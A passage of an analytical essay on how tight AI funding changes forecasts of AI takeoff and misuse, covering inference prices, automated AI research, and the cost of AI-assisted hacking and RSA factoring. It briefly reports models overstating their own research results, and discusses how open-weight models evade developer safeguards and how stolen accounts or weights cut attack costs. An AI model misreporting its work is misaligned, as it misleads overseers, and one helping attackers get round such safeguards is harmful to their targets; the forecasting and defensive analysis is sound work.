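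Prices could rise for a time. Another reader pointed out that investors have been covering AI companies' losses, so subsidies may explain part of the fall in prices. If investors stopped, a developer might raise its prices even though each task needed no more compute than before. Someone who runs a downloaded model on rented chips wouldn't lose a subsidy from the developer, and might pay less rent if large buyers cut back.

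If funding slows, a threefold yearly fall in cost is a reasonable slow case. This assumes that chips keep improving 1.3-fold a year and everything else contributes 2.3-fold instead of tenfold. The 4.7-fold rate is a sensible middle case because Roodman and Bye find that rate for capabilities that have already lost their early price premium.

### How many agents the chips could run

The price of one task matters most for a single attack or discovery. If AI is to replace a large workforce or do the research of thousands of scientists, the number of copies also matters.

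*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents the world's new AI chips could support. Memory chips currently limit AI chip production, so Li and Bye started with projected memory shipments from 2025 through 2027, calculated how many Nvidia GB300 chips or equivalents those could supply, and multiplied by the number of agents each chip can run at once. They estimated that there would be enough compute for tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion using DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper model.

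An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, about 4.2 times as long as a full-time employee. The most capable agents would therefore work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. This comparison measures hours, not the quality of the work. It assumes that all the chips run agents and that there are enough data centres to house them.

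Those employee numbers imply roughly 33 million to 170 million agents. If the first human-level agents each needed 100 times as much inference, as in Ord's example, the same chips could run only 330,000 to 1.7 million of them. That would hardly affect the world's labour supply, but even a tenth of those agents would be a very large research staff for one company.

Li and Bye calculate that customers would have to spend $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year to use just a fifth of this compute at current prices. The leading developers' revenue would reach only about $1 trillion by the end of 2027, even if it kept growing fivefold a year. If demand falls short, the chips' owners will have to cut prices or leave chips idle. A shortage of money for new data centres could therefore coincide with very cheap inference on existing chips.

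### Token prices and tests at a single budget

A scenario should use the cost of a completed task, including failed attempts and any human checking. A common error is to use the price of a token instead. If tokens become ten times cheaper but a new agent uses 30 times as many, each task costs three times as much. Ferreira (2026), in *The enduring paradox of the AI economy*, calls this growth in token use "token amplification" and warns that costs can spiral even as models become more efficient. The total bill can also rise because people give AI more work. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported both the 13-fold fall in prices and OpenAI's soaring internal spending on AI coding.

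Another error is to test an AI at only one level of spending. About 8 per cent of the tasks in AISI's hacking tests needed more than 10 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at that limit would have recorded them as impossible. A low limit also understates progress, because newer models make better use of more tokens. Among models released over the previous year, the hacking time horizon rose about 60 per cent faster with a limit of 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million.

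McFadyen and colleagues recommend measuring performance across a wide range of budgets. High-budget results indicate what a government or large company could do, and low-budget results indicate what someone with little money could do. If a score stops rising as the budget grows, the tester may have imposed a time limit or allowed too few steps, so the AI may not have reached its true limit. Testing only at high budgets can make a capability look more expensive than it is. If an AI succeeds with $10,000 of compute and nobody has tried it with $100, the waiting-time formula may give a wait of several years for a capability that people can already afford.

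## Judging how fast AI could improve itself on a limited budget

AI can speed up its own development through the revenue loop, in which revenue from better AI pays for more compute, and the software loop, in which AI improves its own methods on existing chips. A shortage of money directly weakens the revenue loop but may affect the software loop much less. If so, a developer on the flat path could still go through a fast takeoff. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* can't settle this question because its main model assumes there is no software loop.

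### How a shortage of money breaks the revenue loop

Suppose a developer spends an extra $1 billion on compute, and the better AI brings in $1.2 billion the next year. If the developer spends that on compute too, at the same rate of return, the third round is $1.44 billion and spending keeps growing. If the first billion brings in only $700 million, the next rounds are $700 million and $490 million, and the extra spending fades out after about $3.3 billion in total. Investors can keep the spending going by making up the difference, but only as long as they are willing to lose money.

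Until recently the loop looked strong. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd calculates that leading developers' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing eightfold a year at the time of writing in 2026. Much of the acceleration came from Anthropic, which was growing tenfold a year and made up a growing share of the total. You and Bye's figures for roughly the first eight months of 2026 imply a slower rate of about 6.5-fold a year, and OpenAI's revenue has since stalled. Todd also points out that competition from open models tends to keep prices below the value of the work. A developer can therefore make its AI much more useful without earning much more.

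Epoch AI's GATE, an economic model of AI automation, suggests how large the loop could become if investors didn't hold back. In GATE, more compute lets AI automate more work, and the extra output pays for more compute. The model's optimal investment came to $25 trillion, about 34 times what the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026 and roughly a fifth of annual world output. That is implausible as a forecast, since real investors don't know whether such automation will arrive or which companies would profit from it. But if GATE is even roughly right about the returns, investors could stop paying long before more compute stops being worthwhile for the economy as a whole. Their spending could rise very quickly if they later changed their minds.

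The software loop can also restart the revenue loop. If better methods let a developer on the flat path sell much more capable AI with the same chips, its income may rise enough to end the freeze.

### When the software loop speeds up

If AI can do all the work of a human researcher, better algorithms would let the same chips run more copies of it, so the research workforce would grow without new hardware. But researchers find the easy ideas first, so each further improvement takes more work, and the larger workforce would still have to share the same chips for its experiments.

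Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine these effects in one model. With equal weights for compute and labour, and in the notation of the time-horizon forecast, it is

yearly improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × R^λ

R = (½ × E^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

A (the quality of the algorithms), E (compute for experiments) and β (how quickly ideas get harder to find) are the same as in that forecast. L is the combined research labour of people and AI, and R is the research effort that E and L produce. If λ is below 1, researchers working in parallel partly duplicate each other's work.

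The number σ is the elasticity of substitution. If researchers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to compute, a company that wants the same research at the lowest cost raises its ratio of compute to labour by σ per cent. A high σ means compute and labour can easily replace each other. When σ is exactly 1, the second equation becomes R = √(E × L).

The table shows how much research effort grows when labour grows and compute for experiments stays the same.

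| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | None |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | None |

At a σ of 0.5, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers could only double research effort, because they would spend most of their time waiting for chips. At a σ of 2, they could get most of what they need from careful thought and small tests.

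Whether the loop speeds up also depends on how fast ideas get harder to find (β). Whitfill and Wu derive a condition for each case, holding hardware fixed. If σ is above 1, the loop speeds up when λ is greater than β. If σ is 1, it speeds up when λ multiplied by labour's weight (½ here) is greater than β. If σ is below 1, research effort eventually hits its limit, and the loop can keep speeding up only if β is negative, meaning ideas get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu consider a negative β fairly implausible, because a fixed team of human researchers would then be enough to set off an explosion.

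As an example, suppose that λ is 1, β is 0.7, and the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes six months, which is close to the recent pace. Suppose also that AI does nearly all the research and the number of chips is fixed. The table gives the length of each doubling in months.

| σ | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 6 | 4.9 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.6 |
| Exactly 1 | 6 | 6.9 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 10.4 |
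| Below 1, with research effort at its limit | 6 | 9.7 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 41.8 |

The algorithms become 32 times as efficient in under two years if σ is above 1, but the same gain takes more than eight years if σ is below 1.

If the doubling times with σ above 1 kept shortening at that rate, efficiency would become infinite after 32 months, which is impossible. Genewein and colleagues expect frictions to slow any such process well before that point and produce an S-shaped curve. They add that nobody knows when the frictions would start to matter for AI research.

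The choice of β matters as much as the choice of σ. These numbers imply a λ/β of 1.43, but an earlier estimate for OpenAI put it at about 0.95. At 0.95, with λ still at 1, each doubling would take about 4 per cent longer than the last, even with σ above 1.

Cheaper chips also help. On the flat path, they increase compute for both experiments and AI researchers by 30 per cent a year. With σ at 1 and β at 0.7, this growth would keep the doubling time at about six months indefinitely. With σ below 1, the doubling time would level off at about 22 months. A flat budget could therefore allow steady, fast progress even if the software loop never speeds up.

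### Can AI labour replace experiments?

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, using 27 observations that each covered one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers over that period, and the companies used far more of it per employee. From the size of this response, Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at 2.58, which would mean that labour can replace compute very well.

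Whitfill and Wu then accounted for the growth of AI models. A method that works in a small model can fail in a large one, so researchers may need tests close to the size of the newest model. They calculated how many of these tests a company could run by dividing its research compute by its training compute. The price of one such test rose faster than wages, yet the companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. This version gave σ = −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their economic model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers without running more large tests would produce no extra progress.

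The data are too weak to choose between the two estimates. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed, based on a 2024 news report about OpenAI, that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption fixes the number of large tests in advance, and the second estimate depends on that number. The headcounts include staff who do no research. The companies may also have bought more compute because investors gave them more money or because larger models were selling well, rather than because compute had become cheap compared with wages.

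If large tests are essential, a freeze has a mixed effect. A developer that keeps its training runs at today's size no longer has to pay more for each successive large test. On the flat path, cheaper chips would let it run 30 per cent more of them every year. It could keep improving its methods for models of that size, but it wouldn't learn which methods work at the next size up.

Forethought has argued that limited compute need not stop AI from rapidly improving its own software. One argument is that better researchers learn more from the same chips by choosing experiments carefully and trying ideas at small scale first. Another is that even if compute limits how much extra research labour can speed up progress, that limit may be high. Davidson, who writes for Forethought, finds a limit of several times today's pace more plausible than one so low that extra labour barely helps.

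A loop that fades can still be dangerous if the limit is that high. If σ is 0.8 and AI suddenly and permanently multiplies a developer's research labour by 100, research effort rises 5.3-fold. With the same β and λ as before, the algorithms become 16 times as efficient in about 11 months, instead of nearly five years at the old level of effort. After that, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than it did before the jump. Governments that expected these changes to be spread over five years would have had less than a year to respond.

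*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* considers shortages of human labour and training data as possible bottlenecks, in addition to compute. A shortage of human labour would matter if AI could do only part of the research process. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) distinguishes between improvements that let the same chips do more AI research and improvements that let AI take over tasks only people could do before. If a developer ran a thousand cheap copies of an AI that couldn't decide which results to trust, human researchers would have a huge number of results to check. A developer short of money has a strong incentive to make its AI cheaper to run, so it may get plenty of cheap AI labour without removing this bottleneck.

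Epoch AI has called for experiments to settle the argument about σ. A company could give similar research teams the same AI assistance but very different numbers of chips, then compare how much each team improves a model. If the teams with few chips do nearly as well, labour can replace compute. The test would have to include methods meant for large models, or it would miss the dependence on scale. Companies may not want to run it, because some of their best researchers would spend months without enough chips.

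### The evidence from Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the closest thing to such a test so far. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

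The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause it. Even so, AI working alone could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

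Doubling overall progress requires a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra estimates that increase by working backwards from the doubling. Training compute contributes part of the progress and hasn't sped up, so algorithms must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, or 2 to 3 times once uncertainty about AI's share is included. If experiments and labour matter equally and σ is 1, labour must have risen by the square of that, or four- to ninefold. Researchers are also using up the easy ideas faster, so labour must have risen further, and Cotra's estimate is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about twelvefold.

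The agreement between ten and twelve is encouraging, but it doesn't show that σ is 1, because Cotra assumed that value to get the ten. Twelve times the labour would raise research effort 3.5-fold if σ is 1 and 2.9-fold if σ is 0.8, and nobody can measure progress precisely enough to detect that difference. At 1,000 times the labour, the increases would be 32-fold and 8-fold. This difference matters most for takeoff, but it would become visible only after AI has taken over far more of the work.

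The result is harder to reconcile with a σ of 0.5, because research effort could then at most double, which is too little to make algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. This is moderately strong evidence against a tight compute bottleneck, although the 1.4 estimate for all developers would fit one quite well.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the coming year. Anthropic expects much more compute in that year. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic redacted the analysis of specific bottlenecks.

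### Automated research is a compute bill

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, measured how often the company's agents finished research tasks without help. In October they completed an estimated 46 per cent of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that the agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75 per cent of the time at writing complex code for inference. A developer short of money would particularly want help with inference code, since more efficient inference cuts its largest bills.

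AI has more trouble inventing new methods. In October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* reported a test in which two models tried to come up with a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. They ran thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the method. The test covered only one invention, but it suggests that a model's performance on a few hours of assigned work is a poor guide to its ability to come up with new ideas, and much of a software loop's speed would depend on new ideas. OpenAI wrote in September, in an earlier instalment of *Research acceleration* (2026), that people still set its research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

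The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, at list prices. That is two and a half times the daily cost of a software engineer at $120 an hour, and comes to $600,000 over 250 working days. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day. OpenAI's own cost is probably lower, because list prices include its profit margin, but the chips that run these agents can't serve customers or run experiments at the same time.

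The bill is also growing extremely fast. Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* measures this use in dollars at list prices, so the growth already accounts for falling prices. A developer with 1,000 researchers at the October level would spend $600 million a year on their AI use. After six more doublings it would spend $38 billion, more than three quarters of a $50 billion annual compute budget. If the developer's own cost were only a quarter of the list price, it would reach the same point two months later. Growth in use has to slow within a year on any realistic budget, and sooner on the flat path.

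Spending everything on AI researchers would be wasteful. Suppose a developer has $100 million to divide between AI researchers and experiments, and an even split produces 50 units of research effort. If it spends $90 million on researchers and $10 million on experiments, the formula gives 40 units when σ is 2, 30 when σ is 1 and 18 when σ is 0.5. A lower σ means experiments are harder to replace, so an unbalanced split loses more research effort. A scenario in which a developer has millions of AI researchers should therefore also specify which chips run their experiments.

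### Three shapes of takeoff

*When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on a workshop about automated AI research, describes some observers who expect a rapid acceleration and others who see AI as a mundane extension of earlier tools. On a limited budget, takeoff could have at least three shapes.

| Shape | What has to be true | What an observer would see |
|---|---|---|
| Slower throughout | Experiments are hard to replace, or ideas get harder to find faster than AI labour grows | AI does more of the research, but progress slows soon after compute growth does |
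| Slow, then sudden | Many chips sit idle or do low-value work, and money or a new method puts them to use | Low chip rents and few large training runs, while small models keep improving quickly |
| Fast despite flat budgets | AI labour can replace most experiments, and its growth outpaces the rising difficulty of ideas | A developer with a flat compute budget improves its algorithms at an accelerating rate |

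If takeoff is slower throughout, the flat path roughly follows the time-horizon formula, with each doubling of the horizon taking two years or more. Governments and safety researchers get extra time at every stage. The main mistake a scenario writer could make is to assume takeoff will be slower throughout just because money is short, when this also requires a low σ or a high β.

The easiest pattern to overlook is slow progress followed by a sudden jump. Existing chips would remain after a freeze, and low rents would keep many of them in service for unimportant work. Forecasters call this spare capacity a compute overhang. Suppose a developer spends three years on the flat path, then wins a large government contract and rents enough of these chips to multiply its compute by seven within months. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate that seven times the training compute multiplies the time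 horizon by only about 2.4. The jump would be larger if the developer had meanwhile designed methods that help only at large scale and could now use them all at once.

A new method could have a similar effect without any new money. If somebody finds a way to run AI researchers on a tenth of the compute, a company can run ten times as many the next day. Without extra experiments, this would raise research effort 1.8-fold to 4.3-fold for the values of σ above. If idle chips also let the company run ten times as many experiments, research effort would rise tenfold. A deeper earlier cut in spending would leave more chips idle, but the surge would slow once they were all in use.

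Many forecasters who expect a fast takeoff expect it soon. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. They mean, roughly, an AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They changed their forecast largely because of METR's assessment. If they are right about the date, the economic limit may come too late to matter, because this autumn's tighter lending mostly affects compute coming into use from late 2027. In a scenario with a 2027 takeoff, the leading developer should therefore have a growing supply of chips, whatever has happened to credit.

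Davidson is less confident and thinks the software loop could still go either way. He separates two claims that scenarios often merge. The first is that AI could soon automate AI research completely, making progress much faster than today. The second, which doesn't follow from the first, is that progress would keep accelerating on a fixed stock of chips. METR's findings made Davidson much more inclined to expect early automation, but only moderately more inclined to expect continued acceleration.

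OpenAI may soon provide a better test than Anthropic could. If stalled revenue forces it to increase compute more slowly in 2027, its AI researchers will be improving while its budget tightens. OpenAI's November report includes a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index for its own models, so outsiders could compare growth in capabilities with growth in compute. If compute growth halves and the score then rises only about half as fast, takeoff is likely to be slower throughout. If the score keeps rising as fast as before, AI labour is probably making up for the missing compute.

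Two other explanations would need checking. OpenAI could protect research by taking chips from its customers, in which case growth in compute for experiments might not have slowed at all. It could also copy methods that better-funded rivals had discovered. Copying would be harder to rule out, and it would matter a great deal for a scenario where every developer runs short of money at once, because there would be no richer rival to copy.

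## Revising the threat from misuse

Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with AI's help, such as theft, spying or sabotage. When money limits AI, the price of a capability determines who can misuse it first, so scenario writers can't treat attackers as one group. To work out the order, they can list the possible attackers and how much each could spend, price the harmful task, including failed attempts, and compare that price with what each attacker expects to gain. The waiting-time formula then gives the date when each attacker can both afford the task and expect to gain more than it costs.

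### Budget and motive

In purely financial terms, an attack is worth trying if

p × V > C

where p is the chance of success, V is what success is worth to the attacker, and C is the cost of an attempt. C includes compute, but also people, equipment and the risk of prison. V need not be money. A government may value a rival's military plans far above any market price, and a terrorist may value destruction for its own sake. For such attackers, the budget matters more than the expected profit.

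Dividing both sides by p gives V > C ÷ p. The right-hand side is the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. The security company Irregular proposed this measure. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* finds that this cost first falls and then rises as the AI gets more tokens per attempt. With very few tokens, the AI almost never succeeds, and with very many, it wastes money on attempts that have already gone wrong. The lowest cost per success across these token budgets is the one that matters for a threat model.

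Suppose a break-in costs $500,000 per attempt and succeeds one time in four, so the cost per success is $2 million. The budgets and gains below are invented, and for simplicity every target is equally hard to break into. Each attacker must wait until the cost per success falls to its budget or expected gain, whichever is smaller.

| Attacker and target | Can spend | Expects to gain | Wait if costs fall 13-fold a year | Wait if costs fall threefold a year |
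|---|---|---|---|---|
| State agency, foreign ministry | $100 million | $50 million | None | None |
| Rich gang, large bank | $5 million | $20 million | None | None |
| Small gang, large bank | $50,000 | $20 million | 1.4 years | 3.4 years |
| Rich gang, small company | $5 million | $20,000 | 1.8 years | 4.2 years |
| Individual, large bank | $1,000 | $20 million | 3.0 years | 6.9 years |

The small gang has a good reason to attack but can't pay for it. The rich gang could easily pay to attack the small company but would lose money. Even an attacker who can afford exactly the average cost of one success is taking a big gamble, because that covers four attempts with a one-in-four chance each, and all four fail about 32 per cent of the time.

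If the AI were very cheap from the start, all these attacks could happen at about the same time. With an economic limit, states and rich criminals attack first, and everyone else follows after a delay. The first attackers choose their most valuable targets, so the early harm is more likely to be espionage or a few large thefts than a wave of attacks on small companies. The delay gives other potential victims time to prepare, but they may get little warning, since a spy agency won't announce what it can do.

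### The price of breaking an encryption key

Code-breaking is one of the few areas where outsiders can put a price on a capability. RSA encryption relies on a very large number made by multiplying two secret prime numbers. Anyone who can factor that number, meaning find the two primes, can break the key. Mathematicians have known the best practical method for decades, but it takes a huge amount of computation.

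In 2020, a team used tens of thousands of machines and about 2,700 core-years to factor an 829-bit challenge number, according to *RSA-250 Factored* (2020). (A core is one processing unit of an ordinary computer chip.) That record stood until September 2026, when Eric Lu, an engineer at the AI start-up Cognition, factored an 862-bit number, according to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?* Sixteen days later, Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number and published the result in *RSA-896* (2026).

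Lu and Weis both had AI agents adapt existing software to run on GPUs, the chips most used for AI. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Weis's calculation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years. Lu's took about 13.5 GPU-years, worth roughly $400,000 at market prices. Weis's would have cost about $900,000 at the same hourly rate, but both ran on chips that would otherwise have been idle. *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that monitors such attacks, calls the new records "faster engineering, not a math break". The barrier had been the cost of chips and skilled programmers, and AI made the programming much cheaper.

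Many older systems still use 1024-bit keys. The standard formula for the factoring method implies that factoring such a key takes about 30 times as much work as factoring Weis's number, and would cost roughly $27 million. An intelligence agency could pay that for one important key, but few criminals would. Someone who already controls many chips would pay much less. According to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026), Weis said that 1024-bit keys are now vulnerable to many organisations with large GPU fleets.

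Better methods can lower the price too. Kovacs (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that in November the agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to make attacks on 1024-bit keys cheaper. Ferreira (2026) reported in *Novel attack slashes computing power needed to crack textbook RSA cryptography* that another new attack, on a simplified form of RSA, isn't very practical yet but is already within reach of states.

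The 2048-bit RSA keys in common use remain secure. *Is RSA broken?* estimates that factoring one would be about 35 billion times as hard as factoring Weis's number. At his implied cost, that would take more than $30 quadrillion, or about 250 years of world output. If chips improved 1.3-fold a year and nothing else changed, the cost would take about 66 years to fall to $1 billion. In practice, a cost that high prevents factoring as effectively as a technical limit would, until somebody finds a much better method or builds a powerful enough quantum computer.

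### Hacking at different budgets

Hacking costs far less. In AISI's tests, each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models on two simulated attacks and found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent. The operator needed no particular technical skill to get this improvement. A rich attacker who once had to recruit experts may now be able to buy tokens instead.

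An attempt with 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. It cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, though V4-Pro got less far. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro are open-weight models, meaning anyone can download their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and run or change them.

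AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, also tested the open-weight model Kimi K3 on AISI's simulated 20-hour attack on a company network. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models succeeded in six and seven. If a Kimi K3 attempt costs about $85, each success costs about $850 on average. A real attack would be harder, because the simulated network had no active defenders, there was no penalty for setting off alarms, and the AI started with access to the network.

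Low prices matter most for attacks on large numbers of small targets. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, describe a criminal who is short of skilled labour and wants the largest total profit from many victims, and so can tolerate many failures. If a victim is worth $500 and an attempt costs $85, attacks are profitable only if more than 17 per cent succeed. If an attempt costs $1.19, one success in 420 is enough. Zhuo and colleagues therefore expect attackers to turn to small and obscure systems that weren't worth attacking before. They probably understate the remaining costs when they write that AI can probe thousands of targets "at almost no additional cost", because criminals still have to collect and launder the money.

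Protecting a target well lowers p, and if p is close to zero, a larger budget won't make the attack worthwhile. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges on real software and devices, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra's successful runs were also much cheaper at the same price per token. But neither model solved any challenge in the hardest group, and GPT-6 Astra had no success against fully hardened targets.

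Attacks outside the laboratory also suggest that cost matters. On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre described "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The centre considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel, and thought good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. Persistence makes sense when another attempt costs very little. The rise came in the same autumn that lenders pulled back from AI companies. Tighter credit had no obvious effect on people using the current generation of AI, though it may limit what the next one can do.

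### When the delay disappears

A new open-weight model can suddenly lower the price some attackers pay, so they don't have to wait for the market price to fall. DeepSeek V4-Pro roughly matched Claude Opus 4.5 on AISI's short hacking tasks five months after Opus came out. On tasks that both models solved every time, the cost fell from $12.50 to $0.28, or about 45-fold. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, a drop that large would have taken 18 months.

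Open-weight models also let attackers avoid many of the developer's safeguards. A company that runs its own model can watch for suspicious use and ban customers, but it can't do either once people have their own copies. In the joint test, Kimi K3's built-in safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The testers had to switch off the closed American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, but an ordinary customer would have to get around them.

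Kimi K3 still lags behind the best closed models on the hardest attacks. In one test, the models had to write attacks on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never ran code of its own choosing, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did so for 20 of the flaws on average. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also finds that the strongest closed models keep a clear lead in long operations, where the AI has to recover from setbacks.

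Stolen access also removes the delay, because somebody else pays for the compute. An attacker might buy a stolen account for $100 and run up a $5,000 bill. This works better for cheap tasks than for very expensive ones, since the account's owner or the AI company is likely to notice a $1 million bill before the job is finished.

Ord argues that if most new capability comes from heavier inference, stealing the weights of a closed model would become less valuable for some purposes and more dangerous for others. A thief who wants to run a large business with the model must still pay for all the inference. If each task costs $5,000, then 10,000 tasks cost $50 million, and getting the weights for free saves only a small part of that. For the same reason, open-weight models would become less attractive to ordinary users.

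Other thieves might need only a few answers, for example about how to obtain a dangerous weapon. Five tasks would cost just $25,000. Ord points out that using more inference also lets weaker models reach the required level, so more models would be worth stealing or downloading for this purpose. Anyone assessing a scenario should therefore consider how many runs the harm requires.

### When compute is not the main cost

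Compute may be only a small part of the cost of a harmful project. Suppose a project needs $200,000 for equipment and staff and $20,000 for compute. If compute becomes 13 times cheaper, the total falls from $220,000 to about $201,500. Applying the waiting-time formula to the full $220,000 would give a date far too early.

Other obstacles to misuse can matter more than the cost of compute. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 AI models made no significant difference to whether the novices completed a core set of tasks. Those who got this help already had the models, so cheaper compute would not have removed whatever held them back. Laboratory work also depends on manual skill and practice, which are hard to get from written advice.

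AI could still be harmful in biology despite the trial's result. The trial tested novices, and a trained scientist might get more out of the same advice. AI has also improved a great deal since mid-2025, and a result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out a modest benefit. But the trial suggests that an economic limit on AI offers less protection against biological weapons than it might appear to, because the price of compute wasn't what stopped these novices. The dates in a scenario about such weapons should depend mainly on how quickly AI gets better at replacing hands-on experience and how hard it is to obtain materials.

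### Defenders get cheaper AI too

An AI that can find a software flaw for an attacker can also find it for the software's owner, and falling prices help both. Defenders have some advantages, since they can test their own systems openly and large companies can pay for the best closed models before similar open ones exist. AISI treats the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare. In July it estimated that the gap for hacking was four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

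Fixing a software flaw takes longer than finding it, because someone has to confirm the flaw, write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything else, and get users to install it. Suppose AI finds 100 flaws in a program for $10 each, and each takes an engineer an eight-hour day to fix at $120 an hour. Finding them costs $1,000 and fixing them costs $96,000. If AI becomes 13 times cheaper, the cost of finding them falls to $77, but the cost of fixing them hardly changes. AI can also write some of the fixes, which would lower the cost of fixing, but many organisations would still want a person to approve changes to a payment system or a hospital's computers.

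An unfinished repair can even help attackers, as it helped the open model that built the $1,000 attacks on Firefox. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Irregular withheld the technical details because some of the flaws may still exist in systems people use.

A shortage of money could make this imbalance worse. If AI companies and their customers cut staff, fewer people will be available to fix flaws, while existing AI can keep finding them. Small companies and volunteer software projects would probably suffer most because they have few engineers. Rich attackers and rich defenders may stay evenly matched while poorer defenders fall behind.

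### Slower progress does not mean slower spread

Existing capabilities can spread quickly even if the best AI improves more slowly, and missing this is the most serious mistake in revising a misuse scenario. On the flat path, the best AI's time horizon grows only three- to sevenfold in three years. But suppose a 16-hour hacking job costs $10,000 at the start. If costs fall threefold a year, it will cost about $370 after three years, and if they fall 13-fold a year, less than $5. Far more people could then afford it.

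A slowdown could also bring open models closer to the best closed ones. In February AISI estimated that the time horizon for hacking had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that speed, a model seven months behind the leader can do tasks only about a third as long. If the doubling time stretched to 23 months, as the long-run formula predicts for the flat path, a model seven months behind could do tasks about 80 per cent as long. Defenders would then gain much less from early access. Open-weight developers might run short of money too, and could then fall further behind or stop giving their best models away, but they can't withdraw the models people have already downloaded.

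Zhuo and colleagues consider the possibility that investment dries up and AI reaches a plateau, so that the worst cyberattacks never happen. They accept that this could happen but think it is too risky to plan on. They argue that existing AI already strains current defences, especially when connected to good tools, and that AI has often seemed to stall and then jumped ahead after a new idea, so defenders who relied on a plateau could be caught unprepared.

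The first reason is the stronger one for the next few years, and the attacks reported this autumn support it. Zhuo and colleagues argued in February that attackers tend to adopt automation quickly once it lowers costs, even if it often fails. The UK's account in November fits that prediction, which weakens the objection that criminals might find AI too unreliable to use. The second reason gives little indication of how likely a jump is or how much defenders should spend to prepare for one. Fixing known flaws is worthwhile whether or not a jump happens, but the case for an expensive defence against abilities that no AI has yet shown depends much more on how likely a jump is.

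## Revising the risks of lost control and concentrated power

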